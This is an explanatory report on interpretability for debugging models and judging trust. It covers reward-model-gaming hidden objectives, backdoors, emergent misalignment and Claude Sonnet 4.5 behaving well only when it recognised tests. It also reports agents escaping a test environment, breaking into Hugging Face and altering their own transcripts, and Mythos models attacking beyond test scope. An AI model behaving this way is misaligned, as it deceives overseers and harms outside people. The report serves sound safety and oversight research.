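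## What debugging needs from an explanation

Debugging a neural network means finding a fault, locating its cause, repairing it, and confirming that the repair worked. The cause may be in the training data, the training procedure, or the mechanism the network has learned.

Suppose network A's inputs are sensor readings of how much water two people each pour into a one-litre jug. A sensor sometimes gives a negative reading by mistake, and the developer wants the network to output 0 whenever the total is negative.

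1. *Find.* At (−1, 0), the network outputs −1, a negative amount of water.
2. *Locate.* The hidden neuron, which measures the room left in the jug, outputs 2 at this input, although the jug holds only one litre. The training data had no negative totals, so nothing in the loss discouraged this.
3. *Repair.* The developer can add such examples and retrain, or add a second neuron, ReLU(−x1 − x2), with an output weight of 1.
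4. *Confirm.* With the second neuron, the output at a new input, (−2, 1), is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. At (0.3, 0.4) it is still 0.7.

Someone who debugs a network is usually an expert who can run it, change its inputs and weights, and retrain it. An explanation can therefore be incomplete, or sometimes wrong, as long as it suggests tests that show whether it is right. If a method suggests ten causes, nine of them wrong, and each takes ten minutes to check, the developer will find the right one in under two hours. But tests can only rule out wrong suggestions, so if the method never suggests the real cause, the developer has no reason to test for it.

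### The source tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used attribution to find an unnoticed fault in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They named their paper *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both recognised horses well in the test photographs.

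Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the older classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the classifier's high accuracy did not reveal the problem.

The map suggested a cause, and two image edits confirmed it. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the older classifier labelled the car a horse.

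Looking through thousands of maps is tedious, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar ones automatically. For horses, some groups highlighted the horse and rider, some the source tag, and others surroundings such as hurdles. A person could then look at a few maps from each group and notice the tag without knowing in advance to look for it.

### Planted faults

Researchers can measure how often attributions miss a fault by planting faults and checking whether a method, or a person using it, finds them. Finding one real fault is not enough to estimate this rate, because nobody can count the real faults that stay hidden.

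In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers. In one test, every bird in the training images appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, so a network could tell them apart by the background alone. The attribution maps highlighted the background. In another, some of the training labels were wrong. Maps for the mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels, and so gave no clear sign of the error. They also damaged trained networks by replacing the weights in the upper layers with random ones. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and similar methods hardly changed, as in the earlier randomisation checks.

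They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. The participants saw images, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale. They failed to identify the faulty models from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right. Checking the predictions works for a network with damaged weights, which makes obvious mistakes, but a network that relies on the background can classify every ordinary test image correctly.

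The testers' task is harder still if they do not know what kind of fault to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal to the images of one class. The signal was a small text tag, a stripe or a blurred background. Because they had added it themselves, they could verify that the faulty networks relied on it. They compared the explanations in three situations:

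- *A faulty network and an image with the signal.* The explanation should point to the signal.
- *A faulty network and an ordinary image.* The explanation should differ from a healthy network's, or it gives the user no cause for concern.
- *A healthy network and an image with the signal.* The explanation should not suggest that the network relies on the signal.

Besides attribution, they tested methods that score how much a network uses a concept chosen by the user, and methods that rank the training examples by their effect on an output. None of the methods was effective when the user did not know the signal in advance. The methods did worst with the blurred background, which has no single location for a map to highlight. Attribution methods also highlighted the signal in healthy networks that did not use it.

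A map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one. If 2 of 100 test images have a tag, someone who looks at the maps for 20 random images has a 64% chance of missing both. If a fifth of the images have one, as with the horse photographs, the chance of missing them all is only about 1%. The tag in those photographs was an unusually easy fault to find because it was common, stayed in one part of the image, and obviously had nothing to do with horses.

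Attributions help most when the developer already suspects the fault. A developer who suspects that a hospital's tag affects a diagnosis can collect X-rays with the tag, look at their attribution maps, and then remove the tag and run the network again. The second run shows whether the tag changes the diagnosis, while the maps mainly help the developer decide where to look.

### A blind audit of a language model

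A language model can have a fault that no single input reveals, such as a hidden goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude such a goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim when asked.

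Four teams had three days to find the model's aim. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They combined sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing its aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed.

This is good evidence that access to more than a model's replies can help. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game could not show which mattered more. The training documents also described the invented flaws in plain language, so searching for the right term would lead almost directly to the answer. Developers looking for a real fault will rarely find a document that describes it.

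### From a wrong language to malformed data

A newer method has found the same planted aim without the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method leaves no features for people to label. The reconstructions explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations. AI agents using the method found the root cause of the Marks model's behaviour more effectively than agents using other methods.

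The training does not require the text to be true, and some of it is false. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims usually had the right theme but the wrong details, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Even so, the method helped Anthropic trace a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. One question that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka. The word does not seem to have caused the switch, because the explanations referred to Russian before the model reached it, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea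 that the user's first language was Russian. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model started writing in it.

This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect signs of a foreign speaker in English text and answer in that speaker's language. The explanations were useful even though they did not identify the faulty examples and may have been wrong in many details. They gave the researchers something specific to look for, and anyone could check the faulty examples directly.

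### Neurons as auditing tools

Natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders both take a lot of training. If many neurons are readable, as recent work suggests, an auditor could use them without training anything. Shone and Dunlap tested this on models with downloadable weights. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose relevant neurons based on the text that activates them and what they add to the output.

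| Use | Compared with | Result for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword or similarity search | Generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually worse |
| Steering behaviour | Trained steering methods | About as good |

The comparison with keyword search is probably more relevant at the start of an audit, because nobody can label examples of a fault until they know what it looks like. After that, a trained classifier is usually the better detector.

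Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Some of the models had a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. Others showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Still others had picked up a trait from training data that seemed unrelated to it. The comparison helped an auditor find the trained behaviours and identified neurons behind them.

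The method needs a copy of the model from before the fault appeared. Developers normally have one for their own models, but an outside auditor might not. If the fault arose in the original training run, an earlier copy would also differ from the faulty model in thousands of harmless ways.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

Planted faults give researchers a test with a known answer, and two leading laboratories now organise much of their work around practical problems of this kind. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this change of focus in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had three main reasons. Language models had become capable enough to show behaviours worth investigating, such as deception. Progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks had been disappointing. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviours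 that now mattered most, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows why it wanted practical tests. Researchers could measure how the reconstruction error fell from one design to the next, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the features to be useful. The team felt it had learned little about this in its first six months. It learned much more from trying particular tasks, including detecting harmful requests, where simple probes did better than autoencoders. It concluded that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for. Once researchers know what they want to study, they usually do better to build a dataset for it.

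The team therefore recommends trying the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. The researchers took two contrasting prompts and used the difference between the model's activations on them as a direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

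In this case, internal access made it possible to repair a test that had stopped working, although nobody could fully explain how the model recognised tests. Changing the activations can also have side effects, so the intervention itself might have caused some of the 8%. According to DeepMind's team, ruling this out is a core difficulty of such work.

Some researchers objected to the change. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The two views are compatible if different groups pursue different goals. DeepMind's team argued that an additional researcher is more likely to have an impact by working on practical problems, but it did not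 call for ambitious reverse-engineering to stop.

A year later, the Anthropic team that had developed attribution graphs announced a similar change (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will also continue basic research on how models think and generalise.

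Lindsey emphasizes new demands more than DeepMind's team does. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to investigate what happened and explain it publicly. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps.

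### Internal evidence in incident investigations

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none.

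Investigators with access to a model can usually recover its activations by running it again on the same text. But if an agent has altered the transcript, rerunning the model gives the activations for the altered text. Internal evidence is therefore not fully independent of the transcripts unless the developer saved the activations during the original run.

Anthropic used internal evidence to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests, but it needed only text to find them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. A wider scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million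 it flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes how Anthropic combined three methods to explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic reran the models from points in the transcripts, tested them outside the original situations, and analysed their activations. Rerunning a model shows how often it makes the same choice, and testing it elsewhere shows what it can recognise or will report. Only the activations can show what the model represented but did not write down when it acted.

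Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. The activations matter most for the finding about concealment, because a model can leave its intentions out of what it writes.

An earlier case shows that activations can contain evidence of concealment when the text does not. According to Failure-First's analysis of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders and text descriptions of activations to examine cases where the model broke rules. These methods regularly showed representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation, even when the written reasoning gave no clear sign of them.

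This evidence is useful but needs a comparison. In a cybersecurity test, a feature labelled "security risk" could be active only because the task is about security, and a feature for concealment could be active because the model is looking for hidden data. The evidence would be stronger if the same features were much less active when the model did similar tasks without breaking the rules.

Behavioural experiments can also reveal a good deal without activations. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These actions affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave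 invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

So the model could work out that the people were real. The experiment does not show whether it represented this fact during the attack or only once someone asked. If it represented the fact and attacked anyway, the developer would need to change how much weight it gives to harm. If it did not represent the fact, training it to check whether people are real might be enough. Activations recorded during the attack could help to distinguish the two cases.

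### Matching the explanation to the stage

| Stage | Most useful kind of understanding | Test that settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown fault | Decomposability, along with large-scale reading of outputs | Reproduce the failure |
| Locate the input responsible | Attribution | Change the input |
| Locate the mechanism | Decomposability | Ablate or steer the part |
| Locate the cause in the data | Training-data attribution | Retrain without the examples |
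| Repair by retraining | Algorithmic transparency | Compare the model before and after |
| Confirm the repair | Simulability and decomposability | Predict and check outputs on new kinds of input |

Input attribution alone cannot find a fault in the data. The map of the horse photograph highlighted the tag, but the researchers still had to look through the collection to learn that the tag appeared mostly on horses. Training-data attribution is the natural tool for that step, and how well it works depends on how visible the fault is in individual examples. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) notes that asking a language model to read and judge the documents can work well if they plainly show the unwanted behaviour.

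The source of an unwanted trait is much harder to find when many documents each contribute a little to it. For example, a model trained on another model's answers can inherit unwanted traits even after developers remove every answer that obviously shows them. Rosser and colleagues used a deliberately poisoned dataset and a clean one to develop a method that identifies the planted trait without needing a description of it. Once developers know the trait, they can design tests for it, even if no single document caused it.

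Algorithmic transparency would let a developer predict what retraining on corrected data will do. Deep networks have only limited algorithmic transparency, so the developer retrains and measures the result. This measurement can mislead if the repair only hides the fault. *Unlearning* methods, for example, train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, and developers usually judge them by whether the model now fails questions on the subject, which it could do while still retaining the knowledge.

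Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work like a backdoor, with certain inputs triggering the failure to answer. A model with such a backdoor would pass the usual test because the test questions trigger the failure. Someone who looked at its neurons could see that the facts were still there and then search for a prompt that brings them back.

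## What trust needs from an explanation

A developer debugging a network can test what an explanation suggests, but people who have to trust the network often can't. A doctor may have a few minutes to decide whether to follow a model's diagnosis. A rejected loan applicant may want to challenge the decision but have no access to the model. A safety team has to decide whether to release a system before anyone has seen how it behaves in use. All three need to know how far to trust a model, but an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the others.

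Lipton asked what trust in a model requires beyond measured accuracy. If trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, we can already trust a sufficiently accurate model, and interpretability serves no purpose. But accuracy on a test may not measure what people care about. A model that forecasts crime may predict police records accurately while reproducing the racial bias in them. If police then send more officers to the neighbourhoods it flags, they will record more crime there, and the forecasts will look right.

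Trust also depends on which cases a model gets right. If it makes mistakes only where people do too, we can expect no loss from handing decisions over to it. If it fails on cases that people find easy, having someone check it may always be useful.

### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as the belief that a model will keep to a particular "contract", and a willingness to accept the risk that it won't. The contract might be to give correct diagnoses or not to discriminate by race, and someone can trust a model to do one but not the other. Trust requires something to be at stake, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure it.

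Trust is *warranted* if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. Trust based on a polished interface is unwarranted, even if the model is good. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. Suppose radiologists accept 90% of the advice from a model that is right 80% of the time. Researchers replace it, without telling them, with one that is right 60% of the time, and the radiologists still accept 88%. Hardly any of their trust was warranted, although the first model may have deserved it.

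Some explanation methods fail this test because of how they work. Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same map for a trained network as for a random one, so someone who trusts a network because of its map would still trust it if its weights were randomized.

Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its track record. To trust the reasoning, a person has to understand how the model actually reaches its answers and already have some idea of what good reasoning looks like. A small decision tree for a specialist medical question is easy to follow, but a layperson cannot tell whether it uses the right criteria. A track record comes from tests, so trust in it depends on how closely the test cases resemble the cases the model will handle in use.

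An explanation can also make a model more useful without changing its accuracy. Suppose a credit model is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the groups are equally large. Overall, it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who learns of this pattern can follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for self-employed ones.

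### When to follow a model's advice

What a user needs, then, is a way to tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 80% of cases, a person working alone does so in 75%, and their errors are independent. In each case, the person either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and works the case out alone. If they accept a share r of the model's right answers and a share w of its wrong ones,

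team accuracy = 0.75 + 0.2r − 0.15w

The 0.2 is the share of cases where the model is right and the person alone would be wrong (0.8 × 0.25). The 0.15 is the share where the model is wrong and the person alone would be right (0.2 × 0.75).

If the person accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, r equals w, and the team's accuracy is 0.75 + 0.05r. This is never more than 80%, so the person might as well let the model decide. If the person accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy is 85%. If an explanation then makes all the advice more convincing, and these rates rise to 98% and 75%, the person trusts the model more, but the team's accuracy falls to about 83%.

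*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that looked for this effect. It notes that in eight earlier studies of explanations, the AI alone would have beaten the human-AI team. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the team 75%. Anything that made people copy the AI would have seemed to help in such studies, just as explanations did.

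They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

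The AI's advice improved people's accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a researcher had chosen the highlighted phrases by hand. Explanations of the AI's preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong.

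Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help and learned to rely on it less. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two leading answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Even so, on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the handmade version of these explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

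The participants were not experts, and a wrong answer cost them only a few cents, so they had little at stake in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. The result still fits the apartment-price experiments, in which seeing a model's weights did not help people correct its mistakes. It also fits a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who pooled 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

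More recent work suggests the same thing. In the visual reasoning experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), most of the gain came from seeing the AI's prediction, and the kinds of additional support did not differ significantly. People who saw the AI's probabilities had the highest accuracy and recovered from the most errors, though these differences could be due to chance.

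*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found people rely on AI too little more often than too much, although this varies with the setting. Where people rely on it too little, an explanation that makes them accept more of its advice, right or wrong, would help, but only slightly. In the invented case, raising both r and w by 20 percentage points adds only one percentage point to the team's accuracy.

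As models improve, a person needs better judgement to add anything. If the model in the example were right 99% of the time, a person who accepted 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones would lower accuracy to 98.1%. It may then be better to let the model decide some cases alone and give people only the rest. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calculated that a policy of this kind would have done better than the forms of support given to people.

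An explanation has to help people reject a model's bad advice. Most experiments have not tested for this separately from whether people like the explanation or follow the advice. A good confidence score may be more useful for rejecting bad advice than an account of the model's reasoning.

### The right to an explanation in European law

Someone affected by a model's decision cannot choose whether to follow the model, but they need to know what to dispute. Lipton argued that an explanation helps with this only if it gives clear reasons that could turn out to be false, and if there is some way to change the decision when they do. "You missed three payments last year" meets the first condition because the applicant can produce bank statements, while "Your overall profile indicates elevated risk" is too vague to disprove.

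The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice had to decide what such information must contain.

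The Court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. It does not have to disclose the algorithm, and sending a complicated formula would not satisfy the law. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

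In this report's terms, the ruling requires attribution (which data affected the result, and how) and a limited form of simulability (what the result would have been with different data). It does not require decomposability or algorithmic transparency. An applicant would gain little from a list of what each neuron represents or a proof that training converged.

A company can therefore comply even if it uses a network that nobody understands. To find out how a different income would have affected the decision, it can change the income and run the network again instead of relying on attribution scores. Choosing which changes to report is harder. An applicant who could have succeeded with a higher income, a longer credit history or one fewer missed payment may be able to contest only the missed payment.

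The EU's AI Act adds a second right, in *Article 86*, to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These include many systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services.

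The "main elements" are again mostly a matter of attribution, but none of the four goals covers the system's role. Suppose an official sees a risk score before deciding on a benefit claim. The claimant may want to know whether the official could overrule the score and how often officials do. Only the organisation can answer these questions, however well anyone understands the network.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody owes an explanation under it yet. The duty covers only high-risk systems, and no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amending law published by the Council of the European Union (2026) postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the systems concerned. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025) had described this consequence for Article 86 when it proposed a delay.

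Even then, the amended Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged may not have to explain its decisions to customers under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require it to. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR may therefore limit its impact. Article 86 could still matter where a person uses a score to make the final decision, since it does not require the decision to be automated. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants Article 86 to meet the same standard as the Court's ruling, so that explanations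 let people challenge decisions effectively.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks explaining an opaque model is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected cannot tell which group their case is in.

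Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in the form of meaningful columns such as age and income. The main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
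2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can contest a prediction from this list. A 22-year-old with two prior offences on record can see that the second rule applies. If someone else committed one of those offences, correcting the record changes the prediction. With COMPAS, a defendant cannot work out how a mistake in the form affected the score.

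A readable model can also reveal a fault that a test would miss. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively, so a test on the same hospitals' records would have confirmed it. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. A doctor who reads the rule "asthma lowers the risk" can see that something is wrong.

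One reply is that medicine often relies on evidence that a treatment works without an explanation of why. The philosopher Alex John London, also writing in 2019, pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and argued that careful testing of accuracy should matter more than explainability. The pneumonia model shows the limit of this reply, because a test on old records does not show what will happen once people act on a model's predictions. Doctors test drugs by giving them to patients, and a similar trial of the model in use could show what happens, though at some risk to the patients.

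Another objection is that a readable model helps only people who can judge what they read. The doctor noticed the asthma rule because of medical knowledge that most patients lack. Openness also lets people manipulate a model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

The most serious limitation is that many tasks have no meaningful columns of data. Nobody can write a short list of rules for reading X-rays or answering legal questions. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with training examples, but a network still computes the similarity. Steerling-8B has the same limitation, since only its last step is readable.

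Rudin's argument seems right for credit, bail and similar decisions based on a modest number of recorded facts. It offers little to someone deciding whether to trust a large language model. Rudin also made a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces an opaque model for decisions like credit and bail should report how accurate the best readable alternatives are. This proposal withstands most of the objections, because it lets a court or a hospital see how much accuracy it would gain by using the opaque model instead of one it can read.

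### Showing that a fault is absent

An overseer deciding whether to release a system has to make a claim about every input it might receive. A thousand successes do not rule out a fault, although one reproducible failure is enough to prove that one exists.

If a system passes all of 10,000 random tests, the overseer can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3 cases in 10,000. With 10 million uses a day, that still allows up to 3,000 daily failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same when it recognises a test, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. A deliberate backdoor is even harder to rule out. If one particular three-word phrase triggers it and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion phrases to try.

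A complete understanding of a network would avoid this problem. The output of network A is 1 minus a ReLU, and a ReLU is never negative, so the output can never be more than 1, even on inputs that nobody has tried. Proving this requires the whole formula, because an extra neuron that nobody had examined might add 5 to the output on some rare input.

For large networks, some people hope that interpretability can provide a similar assurance. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writes that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because people cannot fully set the limits of its behaviour. Looking inside models might let developers block all the tricks that get around safety training, instead of finding them one at a time. The hope is strongest for detecting deception, because a sufficiently capable model could give whatever answers its overseers wanted,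 but faking the calculations behind those answers would presumably be much harder.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but now rejects it. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, agrees that behaviour alone is weak evidence but thinks people hold interpretability to a lower standard. Its tools make errors, and there is no list of a model's true thoughts to check them against. Even if a model cannot deliberately disguise its calculations, superposition may hide some of them. An overseer who finds no sign of deception cannot easily tell whether there was none or they missed it. Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to tell the difference.

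A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get round this by running only that part, leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another commenter answered that no explanation so far had captured more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A more basic objection was that even when a sparse autoencoder's features have readable labels, their exact activations can carry information that the labels leave out, so a hidden plan could survive in the part that people believed they understood.

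The same discussion included a good argument for looking inside models. Companies work hard to make their models *sound* friendly and honest, but most experiments on detecting hidden goals by asking questions have used models that had not been refined in this way. In a real product, the internal calculations might be much better evidence than what the model says. This advantage would shrink if developers also began to train models against internal checks.

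### One source of evidence among several

Nanda concludes that no current method, internal or external, will make the monitoring of superintelligent systems highly reliable, which might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. Others include having a second model read the chain of thought, questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt the model to reveal its intentions. Overseers can also edit the chain of thought so that the model treats "this is not a test" as its own earlier conclusion.

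The case for combining methods depends on whether they fail in different situations. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and has an internal check that flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance of deception falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

If the model also passes a behavioural check with the same success rates and independent errors, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 0.5%. But if the second check misses exactly the same deceptive models as the first, the chance stays above 2%, and the overseer has learned almost nothing from it. An internal method can therefore be worth using even if it is no better than the behavioural ones, as long as it catches deceptive models that they miss.

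A method does not have to be sophisticated to support trust. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes", the simple classifiers that had beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. A probe does not explain how the model works, but an overseer can measure how often it is right on examples with known answers.

The 80% detection rate is the weak point of the calculation. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many a check finds, as in the audit of the Claude model with a hidden aim. But a model that had learned to hide a goal from its overseers might be harder to catch than any model that researchers had given a hidden goal. The true detection rate would then be lower than the measured one, and the overseer could not directly measure the difference.
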